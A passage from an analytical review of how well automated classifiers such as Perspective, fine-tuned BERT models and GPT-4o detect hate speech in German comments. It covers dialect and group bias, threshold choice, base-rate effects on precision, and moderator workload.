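The two findings are compatible. Suppose a hateful comment scores 0.45 in English and 0.6 in German. The German score is inflated, but a system with a threshold of 0.8 still misses the comment. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the German version and keep the English one.

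The definitions also differ. Perspective scores comments for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that might drive people out of a discussion, while the newspaper label also covers xenophobia, which a writer can express politely. In another example, *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) tested Perspective on about 3,600 German posts from Telegram and Twitter. According to Nogara and colleagues, the study found that adding widely known antisemitic codes to messages could substantially lower their toxicity scores.

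Google may also have changed the model between the two studies. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, and the newspaper test used the June 2024 version. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) warns that Perspective has gone through several undisclosed retrainings and is unsuitable for comparing countries or periods. The size of the German bias today therefore can't be inferred from its size in 2023.

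A classifier can give German texts higher scores and still distinguish hateful texts from others just as well. If every German score rises by the same amount, the comments stay in the same order, and a higher threshold restores the original decisions. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well Perspective orders tweets in different languages. They took 20,000 random tweets per language from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each one for hate speech. They calculated average precision, which is high when the hateful texts have the highest scores, for these tweets and for the constructed sentences of HateCheck.

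| Language | HateCheck sentences | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| German | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| French | 96.9 | 37.7 |

On real tweets, Perspective's average precision for German is in the middle of the languages tested and higher than for English. The comparison is rough, because average precision also depends on how common hate speech is in each sample (1.0% of the German tweets). Tonneau and colleagues also used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, not its general toxicity score. Still, the results give no sign that Perspective is unusually bad at ranking German texts.

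A site that uses Perspective in several languages should set a separate threshold for each one. *A Change in Perspective*, by Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues, found that the best threshold for detecting hate speech on Twitter was 0.48 in Portuguese and 0.59 in English. Even with these thresholds, Perspective's F1 score was only 0.44 in Portuguese, compared with 0.78 in English. It had scored too many harmless Portuguese tweets higher than hateful ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking. A BERT model fine-tuned on just 100 Portuguese messages ranked the tweets better.

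Another remedy is to correct the scores. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation paper, calculates a toxicity classifier's average raw score on harmless, professionally written sentences in each language and uses it as that language's baseline. This could correct a uniform bias in the German scores, but not the spikes.

A classifier like those in GermEval needs neither remedy, because its builders train it and set its threshold on German comments. It can still treat one kind of German differently from another.

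### What dialect does to a classifier

More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, according to research cited in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025). Dialects are mainly spoken, but people also use them in chats and comments. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) explains that Bavarian has no established spelling and differs from standard German in sounds, words and grammar. For example, "Fia fünfe heid auf Nacht" means "for five o'clock this evening".

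A model that has seen little Bavarian may miss an insult in an unfamiliar spelling, which leaves dialect speakers exposed to more abuse. It may also flag a harmless comment because it resembles abuse in the training data, which silences dialect speakers. This second error is worth looking for because Bui and colleagues cite studies in which English hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag African American English.

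*Digital Guardians* reports that Perspective returned error messages for some German comments when the language was not specified, including "Des häd a Depp a gsogt!" (roughly, "An idiot would have said that too!"). The study's program counted these comments as acceptable. The same thing happened to an insult in colloquial German with no obvious dialect, so dialect was not the only trigger. Setting the language to German stopped the errors, and a newsroom should do the same.

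### Austrian vulgarity

The most useful dataset on this subject is AustroTox (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), built from 4,562 comments posted on Der Standard's website in one week of November 2021. Students, most of them Austrian, labelled each comment as offensive or not and marked any vulgar words. They saw the article's title above the comment. Their agreement on whether a comment was offensive was moderate, with an alpha of 0.49.

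The vulgar words matter because Austrians can swear without attacking anyone, as in the invented comment "Heit is oaschkoit" ("It's bloody freezing today", literally "arse-cold"). Of the 1,543 comments with vulgar language, 437 were not offensive. A program that flagged every comment with vulgar language, and no others, would be right 72% of the time. It would find 61% of the offensive comments and wrongly flag 16% of the inoffensive ones.

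This gives an F1 score of 0.66 for the offensive class, a useful baseline for the real classifiers:

| Model | Offensive comments, F1 | Vulgar words, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GBERT, large, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.76 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 was slightly better than the fine-tuned model at judging whether a comment was offensive, but only when its prompt included examples. The fine-tuned model was far better at finding the vulgar words. Pachinger and colleagues point out that the data contain dialect vulgarities that rarely appear elsewhere but that a model can learn from labelled comments. They suggest having a fine-tuned model mark the vulgar words before GPT-4 judges the comment.

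GPT-4's low score on vulgar words may not be due only to unfamiliarity with dialect. The model had to reproduce the exact words that the students had marked, and a fine-tuned model has the advantage of learning the students' marking habits. The dataset does not record which comments or words are in dialect, so nobody can tell from the published scores whether GPT-4 did better on standard German swear words than on dialect ones.

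The same gap prevents a comparison of false alarms. Anyone could fill it by marking which of the 4,562 comments contain dialect and counting each classifier's errors separately for comments with and without it. The result would probably understate the false positive rate on ordinary comments, because Pachinger and colleagues labeled a comment offensive if three of five annotators found it so, but discarded it if only two did. The acceptable comments most likely to cause false alarms are therefore missing from the data.

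They had also used Perspective to choose the comments, taking all 873 that scored at least 0.9 and sampling the rest from four lower ranges. The proportions therefore differ from those in the forum, and this selection would distort a test of Perspective in particular.

### Prejudice against people who write in dialect

In a related study, Bui and colleagues tested whether language models rate people less favorably when they write in dialect. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated each into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the result. The researchers then showed both versions of a text to ten models, nine open ones and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, and presented them as the work of two different writers.

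In the first task, a model had to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to one writer or the other. The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{dialect, uneducated})}{N(\text{dialect})} + \frac{N(\text{standard, educated})}{N(\text{standard})} - 1$$

where $N$ counts the adjectives assigned to a writer. Suppose there are five adjectives of each kind, and the model gives the dialect writer four that mean uneducated and one that means educated. The standard German writer gets the reverse, and the bias is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

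GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.99 for "careless". In surveys, Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models more often gave them the unfriendly adjectives.

In the second task, the models made decisions about the two writers, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini's bias here was 0.91, so it followed the stereotype about education in more than 95% of its decisions. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Telling a model that someone writes in dialect usually had a stronger effect than showing it the dialect.

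Unfamiliar spelling does not fully explain these results. When Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect text with standard German and randomly garbled about half the words, the bias was weaker for every trait except friendliness.

These results don't measure errors in detecting toxicity. The models judged writers rather than comments, and the texts were encyclopaedia articles. The first task also required the models to assign every adjective to one of two writers, whereas a moderation system assesses one comment at a time and can let all of them through. A model that associates dialect with unfriendliness might rate a blunt Bavarian comment as more hostile than its standard German equivalent, but that would need to be tested.

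### The test that is missing

The closest existing tests leave out either German or comments. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos had three language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. None of these varieties was German, although some of the paper's tables list Latvian under "High German". *Not Safe for All* (2026) includes Bavarian, but it examines the safety filters of image generators, so its texts are requests for pictures.

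Both studies are still useful for designing a German test. Faisal and colleagues measured consistency as 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the standard language and on each dialect. The model Aya-23 scored 99.0 for Finnish, but it rated only 45.6% of the standard Finnish statements correctly and did about equally badly on the dialects. A model can also be equally accurate on both varieties but make opposite errors, such as more false alarms in dialect and more misses in the standard language.

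Another problem is that most of the varieties in that study were artificial, produced by translation software or by programs that apply dialect rules to standard text. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 dialect speakers rated ten answers in a survey on AI-generated Bavarian and found dialect in only five. A language model refused to translate some of the prompts for *Not Safe for All*, which removed a disproportionate share of the most graphic ones. A toxicity test built this way would lose its most important examples.

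A better test would start with real comments by dialect speakers, both acceptable and toxic. For each one, a native speaker would write a standard German version with the same meaning and tone. Other speakers of the dialect would then label the two versions separately, since a teasing remark can sound harsher in standard German. The test would use only the pairs in which both versions got the same label.

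The researchers would run the classifier on both versions with the same threshold. If $b$ is the number of acceptable pairs in which it flags only the dialect version, $c$ the number in which it flags only the standard version, and $n$ the number of all acceptable pairs, the difference in false positive rates is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{dialect}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{standard}} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

If a classifier flagged 60 of 1,000 acceptable pairs only in dialect and 20 only in standard German, its false positive rate would be 4 percentage points higher for dialect, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7. Comparing the toxic pairs in the same way would show whether the classifier misses more abuse in dialect. Bavarian, Swiss German and Low German would each need their own sample, because a model's training data may contain much more of one than of another.

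Two additions would help to explain any difference. A third version of each comment, in standard German with random spelling mistakes, would show whether the classifier misjudges dialect in particular or any unusual spelling. The researchers should also include many vulgar but acceptable comments, like the 437 in AustroTox, because a classifier that treats swearing as an attack would make many of its mistakes on them.

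## Which groups bear more of the errors?

No published German test ranks groups by how often classifiers misjudge comments about them. In tests, several classifiers flagged harmless German sentences that only named a minority. In English, some recent language models miss hatred of women more often than the same hatred directed at other groups.

### Wrongly flagged or left unprotected

A classifier can fail a group in two ways. It can flag harmless comments by or about members of the group, or it can miss abuse of them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call these over-moderation and under-moderation. To compare groups, researchers calculate both error rates separately for each group $g$:

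$$\text{FPR}_g = P(\text{flagged}\mid \text{acceptable}, g), \qquad \text{FNR}_g = P(\text{not flagged}\mid \text{hateful}, g)$$

A classifier with equal false positive rates is as likely to flag a harmless comment about one group as about another. If its false negative rates are also equal, it misses the same share of the abuse against each group.

A single threshold can fail both tests. Suppose a forum has 100 harmless and 100 hateful comments about gay people, and the same numbers about women. The classifier tends to score the comments about gay people higher, whether they are hateful or not.

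| Invented example | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about gay people, flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless comments about women, flagged | 5 | 1 |
| Hateful comments about gay people, missed | 10 | 30 |
| Hateful comments about women, missed | 30 | 55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 20% of harmless comments about gay people and 5% of those about women, and it misses 10% of the abuse of gay people and 30% of the abuse of women. Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrows the gap in false alarms from 15 points to 4 but widens the gap in missed abuse from 20 points to 25. Using 0.7 for comments about gay people and 0.5 for comments about women would give both groups a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. With real scores, separate thresholds rarely equalise both rates this exactly. If a classifier is worse at telling hateful from harmless comments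 about one group, equalising one error rate usually leaves the other unequal.

### "This is my story, as a gay man"

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* (2020) gives an early German example of over-moderation. The organisation ran 198 phrases in English, French and German through Perspective, changing the adjectives the supposed writers used to describe themselves. One phrase, which said that the comment might bring something to the debate and ended "This is my story, as a gay man", scored 71% for toxicity in German, 30% in English and 5% in French. A site that removed everything above 70% would have deleted only the German version.

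Perspective's generally higher scores for German could explain part of that gap, but not why the adjective mattered more in German than in the other two languages. AlgorithmWatch suspected that the cause was the training data, in which people had probably used some names of minorities as insults. That would fit German, where "schwul" is both the ordinary word for "gay" and a common insult.

Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions, though it already had a process for reporting wrong scores. The test is limited because it used made-up phrases and measured their scores rather than whether comments were removed. Later tests of Perspective used other sentences, so they don't show whether these phrases would still score as high.

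### One sentence, seven groups

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides a more systematic test. Its German part, the HateCheck sentences mentioned earlier, has 3,645 short cases in 27 categories. A native speaker wrote templates with a gap for the name of a group, and a program filled the gap with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Jews or refugees. Because German words change form in a sentence ("der Jude" becomes "den Juden" as a direct object), the templates have separate gaps for case, number and gender.

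If a model accepts a sentence about women but flags the same sentence about Jews, the group name must be the cause. The categories also come in contrasting pairs, such as a hateful statement and its negation, or hate speech and a reply that quotes it to object. A model that reacts to single words will misclassify one of the two.

The researchers tested a multilingual transformer that they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, but not on German ones:

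| German sentences | Correct label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement naming a group | acceptable | 67.9% |
| Positive statement naming a group | acceptable | 59.0% |
| Hateful statement reversed by a negation | acceptable | 28.6% |
| Objection that quotes hate speech | acceptable | 31.6% |
| Objection that refers to hate speech | acceptable | 34.8% |
| Direct threat | hateful | 93.6% |
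| Dehumanising statement | hateful | 94.3% |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 63.4% |

The GELECTRA model that Goldzycher and colleagues trained on German posts and comments did worse on sentences that merely name a group. It wrongly flagged most of the neutral ones and 76% of the positive ones, so training on German text evidently doesn't prevent this error.

In February 2022, Perspective did about as well as the multilingual model when using its score for attacks on identity. Its F1 score was 84.1 for hateful German sentences and 54.9 for acceptable ones. The 84.1 is only slightly above the 82 that a program would score by flagging everything if about 70% of the sentences were hateful, as they are across the ten-language test.

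Two gaps limit what the German results can show about groups. Röttger and colleagues left out reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents. They also published scores by group only for French, Italian and Mandarin. In French, the model's macro-F1 was 56.4 on sentences about gay people and 70.9 on otherwise identical sentences about women. Each German case is labelled with the group it concerns, so anyone could make the same comparison for German.

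Newer language models score higher on the German sentences. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 89.65 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with five examples in its prompt, compared with 74.36 for the best fine-tuned model. But GELECTRA classified 89% of the sentences correctly after training on the adversarial examples in GAHD, so a high score doesn't require a large language model. Ghorbanpour and colleagues give no results by group either.

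The remaining errors may instead involve slurs and quoted hate speech. Edman and colleagues found that their model, fine-tuned on English data, classified acceptable HateCheck sentences almost perfectly across languages but was poor at recognising slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that, in English, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral statements about groups, but 71% of reclaimed slurs and 94% of objections that quoted hate speech. A platform using such a model could still remove many comments from people replying to abuse of their own group.

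### When the target is a woman

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, looked for missed abuse in the English version of HateCheck. They gave four language models from Chinese companies 421 templates, each filled with the same seven groups, and calculated an excess error for each group:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

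Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but recognises it for the six other groups, that template contributes 1. If it misses the sentence for every group, the template contributes 0, because the error is not specific to women.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences) above 95%. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech. When "women" replaced "trans people", its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike of one individual. Such explanations may not reveal how a model reaches its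 decision, but the same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentence templates that Hy4 missed for women.

Adding a definition to the prompt did not reliably help. The definition listed sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A German newsroom that wants a model to protect refugees should therefore name them in the prompt and still test whether the model follows it.

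The group that bears the most errors may also differ between systems. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems judged identical content very differently, especially for some groups.

### Does subtle sexism escape more often?

The German misogyny corpus GMHP7k seems suited to this question because its definition of misogyny covers both open insults and condescension, such as telling a woman that she is rather cute but has silly political views. An insult to a woman that has nothing to do with her sex counts as hate speech but not as misogyny.

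Glasebach and colleagues fine-tuned one GBERT model to detect misogynistic posts and another to detect hate speech in general. The misogyny model missed 19 of the 46 misogynistic posts in its test set (41%), and the hate speech model missed 42 of the 158 hateful posts in its test set (27%). This is weak evidence that sexism is harder to detect than other hate. The misogyny model had far fewer positive examples to learn from, and with only 46 posts its true miss rate could be from about 28% to 56%. The hate speech model may also have caught some of the posts that the misogyny model missed.

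The figures do not separate subtle sexism from open insult either, because the corpus has no label for the difference. It probably also contains too few subtle posts, because the researchers found part of their material by searching for words such as "Schlampe" ("slut") and collecting posts from accounts that often published misogyny. Someone could label each of the 460 misogynistic posts as open or subtle and compare the miss rates. The Austrian GerMS-AT comments, few of which contain strong language, would be a useful second test.

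On HateCheck, the multilingual model missed 37% of the German sentences with implicit derogation but only 6% of the dehumanising ones. GELECTRA missed 26% and 2% respectively. These figures suggest that the models miss subtle abuse more often, but they cover all seven groups together, so they do not show whether this is worse for women.

### Why a group's name raises the score

In the training data, many comments that name a minority also attack it, so a classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of hate. This affects members of that minority who want to talk about their own lives. Naming a group does not always lead to a high score, however. AlgorithmWatch found that derogatory terms for Roma produced high scores but the word "Roma" did not.

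A filter that relies on particular words can both miss hate against a group and block harmless comments about it, and changing the threshold cannot fix both errors at once. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of the hateful messages, but it removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in five commercial moderation services, which flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed too much implicit hate against them.

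Some of the bias may already be in the language model before it is trained on labelled comments. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested were most biased against non-binary and transgender people. The study looked at language models in general, so whether the bias remains after fine-tuning for moderation is an open question.

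### Three remedies and what they cost

The GAHD experiments show that the choice of training examples strongly affects both kinds of error. Goldzycher and colleagues added different sets of examples to GELECTRA's original training data and tested the model on German HateCheck each time. The percentages are the shares of test cases it classified correctly.

| Examples added | Neutral statements about a group | Direct threats | Implicit derogation |
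|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 94% | 75% |
| 800 translated texts, mostly hateful | 4% | 99% | 98% |
| 800 newspaper sentences, nearly all harmless | 81% | 67% | 44% |
| 800 examples mainly from contrasting pairs | 94% | 56% | 44% |
| 800 from all four rounds of collection | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| All 7,701 | 94% | 94% | 90% |

**Balanced examples** are harmless texts that name the groups, added to the training data to weaken the link between name and hate. After training on the newspaper sentences, the model accepted far more neutral statements, but it also missed a third of the direct threats because it had partly learned to flag less of everything. Mixing in hateful examples avoided most of this loss in detection.

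**Counterfactual pairs** are texts that differ in only a few words. The two texts in each pair from GAHD's fourth round have opposite labels, so the model had to learn which words change the label. Used alone, these examples had the same side effect, and the model missed 44% of the threats.

Other pairs swap the name of a group and keep the label, which trains the model to treat the groups alike. But the right label can depend on the group. The GAHD guidelines treat migrants as protected only if their group has a history of marginalisation in German-speaking countries, so replacing "Syrer" ("Syrians") with "Amerikaner" ("Americans") in a hateful sentence could make the label wrong.

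**Separate thresholds** for each group, as in the invented example, require no retraining, but the system first has to recognise which group a comment is about, and implicit abuse often names none. A comment about Muslim women would fall under two thresholds. Many people would also object if a site removed one comment and kept another with the same score because they concern different groups. For the language models that Wang and Song tested, a threshold on the model's stated confidence would not close the gap for women, because the models were no less confident when they made mistakes about women.

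### Comments by members of a group

Most of these tests concern comments *about* a group. GermEval 2021 cannot be used to test whether classifiers wrongly flag more comments *by* Muslims, women or gay people, because the organisers released no user information. The website for GMHP7k, *Corpus of German misogynistic hatespeech posts (GMHP7k)*, lists no column describing the writers, and the HateCheck sentences do not come from real commenters. AlgorithmWatch's phrases only imitate people who mention who they are, which most commenters never do. Dialect is easier to study because it is visible in the text.

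A newsroom could ask volunteers to describe themselves for a study, since guessing a writer's religion or sexuality from a username would be unreliable and intrusive. Moderators would pick out the volunteers' harmless comments without seeing the descriptions, and the newsroom would then compare the groups' false positive rates. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% would take roughly 430 harmless comments from each group, and more if a few people had written most of them.

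## How many harmless comments are flagged?

Judging by their error rates on German newspaper comments, the fine-tuned BERT model would flag about 46% of harmless comments and GPT-4o about 17%. On a forum where 3% of comments are hateful, roughly 19 in 20 of BERT's flags and nine in ten of GPT-4o's would be mistakes.

### From a test to a day's comments

These figures use the original labels in *Digital Guardians*, where insults count as hateful. BERT found 280 of the 329 hateful comments and wrongly flagged 577 of the other 1,263. With four examples in its prompt, GPT-4o found 229 and wrongly flagged 221 in the first of three runs.

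Nearly 21% of those test comments were hateful. Suppose instead that a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which only 3% are hateful. BERT would find about 255 of the 300 hateful comments and wrongly flag about 4,431 of the other 9,700, a precision of 5%. GPT-4o would find about 209 hateful comments and wrongly flag about 1,697 others, a precision of 11%.

For any base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the formula is

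$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The 3% is an assumption, because German newspapers do not seem to publish what share of the comments they receive is hate speech. The nearest substitute is the rejection rate, which was about 35% at Spiegel Online in the data of Boberg and colleagues and less than 8.4% for the short Rheinische Post comments that Assenmacher and colleagues studied. Moderators also reject comments for reasons other than hate, so the share of hateful comments is probably lower than either figure.

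The share is lower still on Twitter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found 74 hateful tweets in a random sample of 30,000 German tweets, or 0.25%. The earlier *HateDay* (Tonneau and colleagues) used tweets from the same day and found 1.0%, largely because it also counted attacks on political groups. These attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German tweets.

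| Base rate | Precision, BERT | Precision, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (about Spiegel Online's rejection rate) | 50% | 68% |
| 20.7% (the HOCON34k test) | 33% | 51% |
| 8.4% (upper limit for the Rheinische Post) | 15% | 27% |
| 3% (the example) | 5% | 11% |
| 1% (German tweets, broad definition) | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.25% (German tweets, narrow definition) | 0.5% | 1.0% |

All these figures assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, but either may change. For example, a calm forum could contain fewer of the blunt but acceptable comments that cause false alarms, which would make precision higher than in the table.

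Even when only 3% of comments are hateful, a moderator finds more of them by reading flagged comments than by reading the same number at random. GPT-4o's 1,906 flagged comments include 209 hateful ones, compared with about 57 in a random selection of the same size. BERT's 4,687 flagged comments include 255, compared with about 141.

### Choosing a threshold means pricing the errors

The Perspective API results in *Digital Guardians* show how much a change of threshold matters. Here they are converted to 10,000 comments, again with 300 hateful ones:

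| Threshold | Hateful comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 140 | 1,436 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 83 | 492 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | about 40% |

(The last row depends on a single false alarm in the test, so the true precision could be very different.)

No threshold is correct in itself. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and $p$ is the probability that a comment is hateful, flagging it is the cheaper option when

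$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

A newsroom should flag all comments that score above 0.1 if it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, but only those above 0.9 if it considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss.

The choice between classifiers also depends on the base rate. In the HOCON34k test, BERT found 51 more hateful comments than GPT-4o and raised 356 more false alarms, or 7 for each extra comment found. In the forum with 3% hate, that number rises to 59. An editor who would accept 10 false alarms to avoid one miss should therefore prefer BERT on the test data and GPT-4o in the forum.

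BERT's threshold suits the HOCON34k moderators, who review every comment anyway, so a false alarm costs them almost nothing. (The flag doesn't save them any reading either. It can only tell them what to read first.)

The same setting would be indefensible if the system deleted comments automatically. It would delete about 17 harmless comments for every hateful one, and someone who posted ten harmless comments could expect to lose four or five of them.

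### Who pays for a mistake?

The three ways of handling a flagged comment put the cost of a mistake on different people.

| What the site does with a flagged comment | If the comment is harmless | If the comment is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes it and asks a moderator to check | The moderator loses about half a minute | Readers can see it until the moderator acts |
| Holds it until a moderator decides | The moderator loses the same time and the writer has to wait | Readers never see it |
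| Removes it automatically | The writer loses the comment and readers lose the chance to answer it | Readers never see it, and no moderator has to read it |

When the classifier misses a hateful comment, the cost falls mainly on the people under attack, whichever design the site uses.

Holding flagged comments for review delays harmless ones too, and the length of the delay depends on staffing. Two moderators who each read 100 comments an hour for eight hours would get through 1,600 of the 1,906 comments GPT-4o flagged. The other 306, about 270 of them harmless, would still be waiting at the end of the day, when the discussion may have moved on.

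Automatic removal leaves it to the writers to notice mistakes and complain, which they can do only if they know what happened. According to a document from the media regulator RTR, Der Standard told the Austrian authorities in March 2024 that users' accounts show their deleted posts and the reasons for deletion. This makes mistakes easier to correct.

Assenmacher and colleagues recommend using their data only for systems that support moderators or that *accept* comments automatically. Automatic acceptance benefits from a low base rate of hateful comments. GPT-4o would leave 8,094 of the 10,000 comments unflagged, and only about 91 of those, or 1.1%, would be hateful. A newspaper that checks every comment before publication could publish the unflagged ones immediately. The improvement is modest, however, because only 3% of the published comments would be hateful if the newspaper published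 everything unread.

### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

The rule for choosing a threshold works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores can be read as probabilities. To check this, staff can group labelled comments by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its comments that are hateful.

A classifier that passes this check on test data can fail it in the forum, because calibration also depends on the base rate. If the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else does, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from

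$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

On the HOCON34k test data, where 20.7% of comments were hateful, a score of 0.8 from a classifier calibrated on that data means an 80% probability that the comment is hateful, or odds of 4 to 1. In a forum where 3% of comments are hateful, the same score means odds of about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of only 32%.

The correction is even larger for classifiers trained on balanced data. Assenmacher and colleagues discarded accepted comments until half of their data was abusive, a common way to keep a model from ignoring the rare class. If scores are calibrated to such data, a comment scored 0.8 has an 11% probability of being abusive in the same forum. A newsroom that removed every comment scored above 0.8 would mostly remove harmless ones.

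### Sending the doubtful cases to people

With calibrated scores, a site can use two thresholds. The program decides comments with high or low scores, and moderators decide those in between. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) gives a general version of this rule, in which the classifier's label stands if its uncertainty is below a set limit. Otherwise, a person decides. The paper treats the person's decision as correct, which is optimistic because moderators often disagree with each other.

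Here is an invented example with a classifier better than either BERT or GPT-4o:

| Score | Comments | Hateful ones among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 8,500 | 35 | published automatically |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,400 | 170 | made by a moderator |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 95 | removed automatically |

At 100 comments an hour, the moderators need 14 hours instead of the 100 hours it would take to read everything. The system publishes 35 hateful comments and removes 5 harmless ones.

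Nearly all of the time saved comes from automatic publication, as it would in any forum where hate is rare. If 300 of 10,000 comments are hateful, even a flawless program for automatic removal would save only three of the 100 hours needed to read every comment, though it would also spare moderators some distressing material. If moderators read the 100 comments with the highest scores instead of having them removed automatically, they need one more hour, and no harmless comment disappears without a person having seen it.

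If moderators cannot read the whole middle band, they have to choose which comments to review first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared sending them the comments with the highest toxicity scores and sending them those with the most uncertain scores. The second strategy worked better, presumably because a moderator's decision adds little where the model is already right. But it assumes that the program may remove high-scoring comments without human review. Where only a person may remove a comment, the paper suggests sending moderators a mixture of both kinds.

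A model that answers only yes or no has no middle band, but disagreement among several such models can provide one. Steigerwald and colleagues found that, in the winning systems of GermEval 2026, six of the nine voters were unanimous on roughly nine in ten tweets. On 3.5 to 7.1% of tweets, depending on the task, no more than four of the six agreed. If moderators reviewed only these, they would read 350 to 710 of every 10,000 tweets, but they would miss the mistakes that all the models share. Steigerwald and colleagues say the role of such classifiers is to assist people.

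### How much reading is left?

The speed of 100 an hour comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, who assume it for tweets based on reports that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day. It may be a little slow for short comments, since crowdworkers in a pilot study for the Rheinische Post data averaged 18 seconds per comment, or 200 an hour.

At the slower speed, reading all the roughly 26,000 comments that Der Standard received each day in 2017 would take 260 hours. If 3% were hateful, reading only the comments BERT flags would take about 122 hours, slightly more than a full day's work for all 15 members of the moderation team. Reading only those GPT-4o flags would take 50 hours, but GPT-4o would miss about 240 hateful comments a day, twice as many as BERT.

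*HateDay* found similarly poor results on real tweets. Even with the best public classifier for each language or country, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20 to 40% in most cases. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports a better result for Nigerian Twitter, where reviewing 1% was enough to find 60% of the hate. This would mean reviewing about 9,200 tweets a day, which the paper describes as feasible for a small team.

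The rules for reviewing matter as much as the classifier. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) estimate that reviewing enough German tweets to cover 80% of the hateful ones would cost $13.6 million a year if three people checked each tweet at 100 tweets an hour. With one reviewer per tweet and 200 tweets an hour, the estimate falls to $2.3 million.

### How good would a model have to be?

One might reply that language models now make fewer errors, so these figures will soon be out of date. The formula shows how much better they need to be. Precision reaches 50% when there are as many false alarms as correct flags, which happens at a false positive rate of

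$$F = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi}$$

If 3% of comments are hateful, a model with GPT-4o's recall can wrongly flag at most 2.2% of the harmless ones for half of its flags to be correct. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17.5%, about eight times that limit. For a model that found every hateful comment, the limit would be 3.1%. For a precision of 90%, which is still low for automatic removal, the limit at GPT-4o's recall is 0.24%, or 23 false alarms among 9,700 harmless comments.

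Some of GPT-4o's false alarms were probably due to labelling errors. After the relabelling, which favoured GPT-4o, its false positive rate without examples in the prompt was about 8%. At that rate, its precision in the forum would be 22%.

At its highest threshold, Perspective had a low false positive rate because it flagged almost no comments. A useful classifier also needs high recall, and achieving both is hard.

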